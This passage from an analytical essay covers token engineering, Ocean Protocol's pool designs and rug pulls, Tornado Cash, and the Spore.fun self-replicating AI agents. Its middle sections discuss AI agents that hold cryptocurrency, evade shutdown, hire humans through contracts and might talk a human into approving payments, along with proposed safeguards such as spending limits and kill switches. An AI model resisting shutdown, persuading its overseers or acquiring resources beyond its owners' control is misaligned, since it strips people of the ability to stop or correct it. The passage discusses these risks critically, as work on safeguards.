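Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the wait is four blocks, or 48 seconds, when *q* is 75%, and still only 20 minutes when *q* is 99%. To shut out Tornado Cash completely, validators would also have had to reject other validators' blocks that contained its transactions. They could have done this, but most of them considered it a worse threat to Ethereum than Tornado Cash was.

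Six users sued the Treasury, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase funded the lawsuit. A federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024 (*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). The sanctions law allows the government to block property, and the judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

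The authorities had more success against the developers than against the software. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

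A single program can therefore be hard to stop if its developers give up control and the network's operators won't act against it. But the developers have to choose to give up control, and many smart contracts include a way to pause them. Tornado Cash also only moves money that people bring to it, while an AI that is supposed to act in the world needs much more than a contract nobody can delete.

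### AI agents that hold cryptocurrency

Software of this kind now exists in the form of AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers have been giving these agents cryptocurrency to spend. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that this creates new ways for AI to do harm. They imagine an owner who tells an agent to increase its holdings but doesn't constrain how, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

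Marino and Juels group the new dangers under autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that nobody may be able to halt or reverse what the agent does, so the pyramid scheme could keep defrauding people after everyone knows about it. Anonymity makes it hard to trace the scheme to the agent, or to tell an agent's payments from a person's. Automaticity refers to contracts that pay out automatically when someone meets their conditions. An agent could use them to hire helpers who don't trust it or even know what it is.

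This argument is about what could happen, has no experiment behind it, and sometimes overstates how little people can do. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", but they also explain that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and The DAO's attacker lost the money to a rule change. They are more convincing when they say that control is easiest where cryptocurrency meets the ordinary economy, at exchanges and at companies that hold customers' wallets, and that some of these check their customers badly.

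Marino and Juels propose safeguards that begin before the agent has any money. They say developers should test how it behaves with cryptocurrency, set spending limits, require a second signature on payments and build kill switches into any contracts it creates. Wallet companies and exchanges should watch for suspicious patterns, and stablecoin issuers could ask for proof that a human approved an unusual payment. Marino and Juels concede that an agent might talk a human into approving such a payment.

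Spore.fun is the closest thing to the AI DAO in McConaghy's 2016 essay. Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it over four months for *Spore in the Wild*. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent on the social network X, traced the agents' money on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

Each Spore.fun agent had its own wallet and X account. It ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps even the machine's owner from seeing or altering what happens there. When it started up, the agent issued a token and promoted it online, and it was meant to pay for its computing with the proceeds. If the token reached a market value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days,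 the agent was to delete itself.

The first agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, none of these 13 descendants was still running, but the original was, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Outsiders caused most of what happened to Adam and Eve. Speculators rushed into the agents' tokens almost immediately, for reasons that had little to do with the agents' settings. Automated traders bought new tokens the moment they appeared, and the developers had to write two rounds of defences. People on X found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the insult many times, because it stored everything anyone said to it. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations, Adam was posting that it wanted no human involvement in its offspring, while Eve was posting that it welcomed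 suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different stored memories and the randomness of language models, and they caution against reading it as a sign of intent.

The agents also depended on people who could cut them off. X limits how much any account can post and can suspend accounts that it considers inauthentic. The developers had a kill switch. Somebody owned the sealed processors, and the money to rent them came from traders, who did eventually lose interest in joke tokens. Hu and Rong call the agents' independence provisional, but even that seems to overstate it, since the agents' creators had to step in twice in a few months. Their independence might last longer if more of the underlying services were decentralized too, as Hu and Rong expect.

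McConaghy had written that a stupid AI could be dangerous as long as it kept gaining resources. Spore.fun's agents were free to gain resources but mostly didn't, because strangers had to want what they were selling. McConaghy's later slides, *bci/acc*, make a different argument about a smarter machine: "It's smart, so it's decentralized, so you can't unplug." In the 2018 essay, decentralization made up for a lack of intelligence, whereas in the slides intelligence is supposed to lead to decentralization. Spore.fun can't settle whether it would, because the developers supplied the decentralized machinery themselves.

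Allen and colleagues, whose survey Juels co-edited, think that much of the talk about "autonomous" agents confuses acting on one's own judgement, which AI agents increasingly do, with resisting tampering and shutdown, which some smart contracts do. A wallet gives an agent neither ability. It lets the agent pay for things without asking, but whoever runs its servers can still turn them off. Allen and colleagues nevertheless list unstoppable agents among the dangers that researchers need to assess.

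Much of the current work aims to make agents easier to control. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes commercial agent wallets with spending limits, approved-recipient lists and payment delays. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that financial firms want an agent that stays within its instructions and keeps records for the people accountable for it, and have no use for one that can do anything. These limits protect only against agents whose owners choose to impose them. Spore.fun's developers kept the kill switch even though they wanted agents that supported themselves with their own earnings.

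## What became of the essay and its remedy?

The essay's remedy was to get the incentives right before anyone needs a kill switch. In the second article of the series, McConaghy defines token engineering as "the theory, practice and tools to analyze, design, and verify tokenized ecosystems". He begins with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940. He attributes the collapse to resonance, while engineers now mostly attribute it to a related effect called flutter, but the lesson is the same. His professors in Canada showed the film several times, and at graduation he received the iron ring that Canadian engineers wear as a reminder of their responsibility. He wanted people who launch token systems to feel the same responsibility.

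### Designing tokens like optimizers

Economists already have a theory of incentives, mechanism design, which they use to start from a desired outcome and work out rules that lead self-interested people to it. McConaghy admired it but pointed out that economists rarely get to launch an economy. Engineers often launch optimizers, so he compared blockchains to evolutionary algorithms in the hope that token designers could borrow engineers' habits.

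Evolutionary algorithms and blockchains are most alike in how they give rewards. In roulette wheel selection, a common method, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, just as a Bitcoin miner's chance of winning a block is proportional to its hash rate. Punishments differ more, because an evolutionary algorithm only drops a poor candidate, whereas some blockchains can also take part of a cheater's deposit.

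McConaghy turns the comparison into a method with three steps.

1. Formulate the problem. The designer lists who will take part, what they want and how they might attack the system, then translates the list into objectives and constraints that the system can measure.
2. Try an existing pattern. Someone who needs a list of honest data sellers, for example, might use a token-curated registry, in which applicants put down a deposit and token holders vote on anyone whose entry is challenged.
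3. Design a new pattern if no existing one works, using familiar parts where possible.

McConaghy suggests adding a constraint if a pattern leads to unwanted behaviour, but that is how AI whack-a-mole starts. Earlier in the article, he warns people who build ordinary optimizers to rethink their whole approach if they keep adding constraints. He leaves this warning out of his advice to token designers, who probably need it more.

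McConaghy also wanted simulators for token design. Manufacturing a modern chip costs more than $50 million, so engineers first test the design in software, and a good engineer may use tools that cost $1 million a year to license. Circuit simulators arrived in the 1970s. Of token design, McConaghy wrote, "It isn't even 1970 yet," because designers were launching what they hoped would be billion-dollar systems with almost no tools.

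Because people are harder to model than transistors, McConaghy suggests paying some of them to invent attacks on a simulated system, and limiting the damage from rare events instead of trying to predict them. Since simulation "will never be perfect", the community must also be able to change the system later, perhaps with a hard fork that gives it a new objective function.

McConaghy added that some things are dangerous to pay for at all. If a system pays people for having a good reputation, they will game their reputations. He thought payment was safe for other goals, such as "maximize sharing of data", which was Ocean's purpose.

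### A test on Ocean's users

Ocean lets people sell access to data. Each dataset has its own token, called a datatoken, and a buyer spends one datatoken to use the data. In V3, which opened in the fall of 2020, each datatoken traded in its own pool (Ocean Protocol, *Technical Whitepaper*, 2020). The pool was a smart contract that held datatokens and OCEAN, the project's main token, and set the price from the balance between them. Anyone could stake on a dataset by adding tokens to its pool in return for a share of the pool and its trading fees.

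McConaghy had already built a simulator, TokenSPICE, named after the standard circuit simulator. *Ocean Market Balancer Simulations* (McConaghy, 2021) describes how he used it to plan the release of the 51% of Ocean's tokens set aside for future work. Equal payments over ten years ended too abruptly. Payments that halved every four years, like Bitcoin's, put too many tokens on the market early. He chose a schedule that also halved every four years but started at 10% of the full rate and rose in steps. This was a sensible use of a simulator, because Ocean controlled the schedule. For customers' behaviour, he relied on an assumption that marketplace revenue would at most double in a year, depending on how much Ocean spent on development.

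McConaghy didn't simulate trading in the V3 pools. Other projects already ran similar pools, and he judged that a detailed simulation wasn't worth the time. Ocean's developers tested the code, and Ocean launched with warnings that the market was a beta. "Test in prod", McConaghy wrote with a winking face, meaning that the live market was the test. Some users made money and some lost it.

Publishers tended to put few datatokens into a new pool, so the price rose sharply as soon as people staked OCEAN. Ocean raised OCEAN's share of new pools from 10% to 50% and then 70%, which McConaghy says helped a lot. But users also suffered rug pulls, in which someone with a large position withdrew it and left the other stakers with a loss.

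A simplified pool shows how this could happen. Suppose it gives both tokens equal weight and charges no fees. If it holds *x* OCEAN and *y* datatokens, the price of a datatoken is *x/y*, and the pool keeps the number of shares equal to

$$S=\sqrt{xy}.$$

A publisher opens the pool with 100 OCEAN and 100 datatokens, which cost nothing to create, and receives 100 shares. Ana likes the dataset and stakes 300 OCEAN. The pool now holds 400 OCEAN and 100 datatokens, so there must be $\sqrt{400 \times 100} = 200$ shares, and Ana gets the 100 new ones. The publisher then returns its 100 shares and withdraws only OCEAN. To back Ana's 100 shares, the pool must keep 100 OCEAN alongside its 100 datatokens, so the publisher leaves with 300 OCEAN.

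The publisher has made 200 OCEAN. Ana owns everything left in the pool, which is 100 OCEAN and 100 datatokens that perhaps nobody wants. If she had withdrawn first, she would have got her 300 OCEAN back.

V4 changed the staking rule. According to Ocean Protocol's *OceanONDA V4 is now live with data NFTs* (2022), the contract would create datatokens whenever someone staked OCEAN, keeping the price steady, and destroy them whenever someone withdrew OCEAN. The table shows the same events under each rule.

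| | Old rule (V3) | New rule (V4) |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher opens the pool with 100 OCEAN | 100 OCEAN, 100 datatokens, price 1 | 100 OCEAN, 100 datatokens, price 1 |
| Ana stakes 300 OCEAN | 400 OCEAN, 100 datatokens, price 4 | 400 OCEAN, 400 datatokens, price 1 |
| Publisher withdraws | Takes 300 OCEAN and leaves 100 | Takes 100 OCEAN and leaves 300 |

Under the new rule, Ana's 300 OCEAN is still there. She could still lose some of it, because anyone who holds datatokens outside the pool can sell them into it. Someone who sold 300 datatokens into the final V4 pool would take out 150 OCEAN. McConaghy also saw this danger, and several of his candidate designs released the publisher's datatokens gradually.

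This time he planned to simulate the market properly. On each pass through TokenSPICE's loop, every simulated participant takes a step, such as staking or selling. The participants trade through the actual contract code on a private test blockchain, so the programmer doesn't have to translate the contracts into equations and risk getting them wrong. The job was far from done in May 2021, when McConaghy wrote "THIS IS A LOT!" beside the list of remaining tasks. The published code does include models of both V3 and V4.

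A simulator like this reproduces the contracts exactly, but a programmer still has to decide what the people do. It would have exposed the rug pull only if someone had included a publisher who wanted to run off with the money. That would have been easy to think of, because other exchanges with this kind of pool had already had rug pulls by the fall of 2020.

### Rewards for using data

In June 2022, Ocean announced that V4 had solved rug pulls and began data farming, a program that paid OCEAN to people who supported useful datasets. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Ocean Protocol Devs Introduce Data Mining*, the payments at first went to people who staked in the pools, and rose with the use of the datasets they had chosen. Ocean paused the program after four weeks to build a different way of staking.

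The replacement, veOCEAN, arrived on 26 September. Holders locked up their OCEAN for up to four years and received more veOCEAN for longer locks. They then assigned it to datasets without putting anything into a pool. According to a promotional article on the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato, this removed the risk of rug pulls. V4 was supposed to have removed that risk less than four months earlier. Ocean's market dropped the pools, and Ocean Protocol's *Liquidity Pools* tells anyone with tokens still in one to withdraw them by calling the contract manually.

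The new rewards favoured datasets with high sales. Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming* describes the aim as driving "data consume volume", the amount people spend on data. Like hash rate, sales volume is a proxy for something a computer can't check, in this case whether the data is useful. A computer can check sales volume, but sellers can easily fake it by buying their own data and getting most of the money back, which Ocean calls "wash consume".

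Ocean Protocol's *Volume DF* describes the defence, which capped rewards at a fraction of sales. For ordinary datasets the fraction was 0.001, so a seller who spent 1,000 OCEAN on their own data could earn at most 1 OCEAN in rewards. The fraction depended on the fees Ocean charged, presumably so that faking a sale would cost at least as much as it earned. Ocean describes no actual case of wash consume.

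Ocean Protocol's *Reward Schedule* allocated about 503 million OCEAN to data farming over several decades, with the same halvings and gradual start that McConaghy had chosen in his simulations. The main phase began on 15 March 2023, but Ocean retired the main rewards on 3 May 2024. The likely reason was a token merger, formed that March, with two other AI projects, Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean later pulled out. Nobody has maintained TokenSPICE since mid-2023.

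Much of this history looks like whack-a-mole. Ocean changed the token mix because prices jumped, created matching datatokens because large holders drained the pools, and capped rewards because sellers might buy their own data. Engineers often release something, find faults and fix them, and Ocean had warned its users and planned to raise the amounts at risk gradually. But McConaghy had used the bridge as a lesson in finding faults before the public does, and Ocean's users lost money to a fault that a few lines of arithmetic would have revealed.

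The switch to veOCEAN was a better kind of fix, closer to what McConaghy had done with circuits. Once holders could withdraw only their own tokens, there was no shared pool to drain, so nobody had to write a rule against draining it. But under the new design, someone who had locked up OCEAN for four years couldn't sell it if the price fell.

### Who took up the idea?

The name "token engineering" caught on. A textbook chapter, *Web3 and Token Engineering*, defines the field in almost exactly McConaghy's words. Token Engineering Commons, a community of practitioners, adapts his definition and also calls the field "a discipline of responsibility". HackerNoon's *Token Engineering* describes an academy with courses, study groups and grants. Consultants were interested too. *Token Ecosystem Creation* (van Ammers, Lundy and colleagues, 2021), a design guide from the venture firm Outlier Ventures,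 thanks McConaghy for his feedback.

McConaghy's approach seems to have had less influence. HackerNoon counts him among several important figures but gives most of the credit for the field's framework to the engineer Michael Zargham, who treats token systems as complex systems. Token Engineering Commons mentions a different simulator, cadCAD, in its definition.

The essay's warning that Bitcoin had gone rogue drew hardly any direct reply. Infoshare's copy shows that people shared the essay, but neither Bitcoin's defenders nor AI safety researchers appear to have taken up its central argument. This may be because critics of Bitcoin's electricity use could make their case without calling it a life form, and AI researchers already had the paperclip maximizer to illustrate theirs.

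The comparison between token design and AI safety also predates the essay. In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) argued that both fields face the same problem of trying to control something complex and clever with "a very simple and dumb system whose properties once created are inflexible". His AI example is a round of whack-a-mole. People tell an AI to cure cancer, and it decides to kill everyone. They forbid that, and it freezes everyone instead.

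Buterin describes AI safety as people with an IQ of 150 trying to control machines with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics, the design of blockchain incentives, as using rules with an IQ of 5 to control people with an IQ of 150. This seems a better description of Bitcoin than McConaghy's. It treats the people as the clever optimizers and the blockchain as a crude attempt to direct them, which fits what miners do.

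McConaghy mostly wants designers to choose better goals and test them, while Buterin puts more weight on being able to step in when the goals turn out to be wrong. Buterin suggests trustees with just enough power to rescue a fund, built-in delays, and mathematical proofs that a program can't take certain actions in less than, say, seven days. He was writing in July 2016, while a delay in The DAO's rules was giving Ethereum's users time to organize their rescue. A delay might also have helped Ana, who could have left first if the publisher had needed to announce a large withdrawal a week ahead.

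About five years after Buterin's essay appeared, a reader reposted it on the forum LessWrong and offered $100 for good posts that applied ideas from one field to the other. One commenter observed that cryptocurrency would let a clever enough program earn money and hire people without opening a bank account. The commenter doubted that this mattered much for the largest risks, since a superintelligent AI could probably take over the ordinary financial system just as easily.

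A more basic objection is that incentives may be the wrong tool for some of these problems. In *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider asks what forms of governance people give up when they try to do without trust, and what a system of measured rewards leaves out. Ocean's reward rule illustrates the second problem. It could count what people spent on a dataset, but a good dataset with few buyers would earn its supporters very little.

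### Machines without owners

McConaghy always saw promise as well as danger in ownerless machines. According to BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, he published "Nature 2.0" on 6 June 2018. It imagines AI and blockchains creating a future of abundance. Excerpts in P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0* describe a self-driving car that owns itself. It earns fares and pays for fuel and repairs, and because no human owner takes the profits, they can go to a basic income for everyone. Trucks, roads and power grids could do the same.

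The car here is generous because it has no owner, which is also why an AI DAO is frightening in the rogue essay. McConaghy recognizes this, calling AI DAOs "a double-edged sword" and mentioning a darker version in which people accidentally hand all their control to the bots. But he doesn't apply his lesson about objective functions to the car. A car that tried to pay out as much as possible might put off replacing its brakes, and someone would have to anticipate that.

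The economics are also doubtful. If one self-owning car has low costs, others will too, and unless somebody limits their number, they will undercut each other until fares barely cover expenses, much as miners add machines until electricity costs take most of the reward. Rides would then be cheap, but there would be little money for a basic income.

By 2021 McConaghy was thinking of building such things himself. His slides on how TokenSPICE could make Ocean safer end with a plan to combine it with MOJITO, his circuit-design program, to evolve new smart contracts. He describes the possible results as "AI DAOs that own themselves" and adds that this will be fun.

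McConaghy later argued that people can't prevent such machines and should try to keep up with them. His slides *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, which seem to date from late 2023, list six responses to the risk from superintelligent AI, including unplugging it, slowing it down and accepting it as evolution. Better incentives are not among the six. He favours giving people a "competitive substrate" by linking brains to computers, at first with glasses and headsets and later with implants, until human minds run entirely on silicon. Genetic Literacy Project's *Convergence of AI and the blockchain* (2023) reports warnings that combining AI with blockchains faces daunting technical obstacles.

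In the slides, McConaghy calls any smart contract without a governing body "sovereign". He also applies the term to Predictoor, an Ocean service in which people run bots that publish predictions. Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming* records that on 3 December 2026 Ocean ended its rewards for running those bots. The contracts may well stay on the blockchain for years, but the people running the bots have lost one of their reasons to continue.
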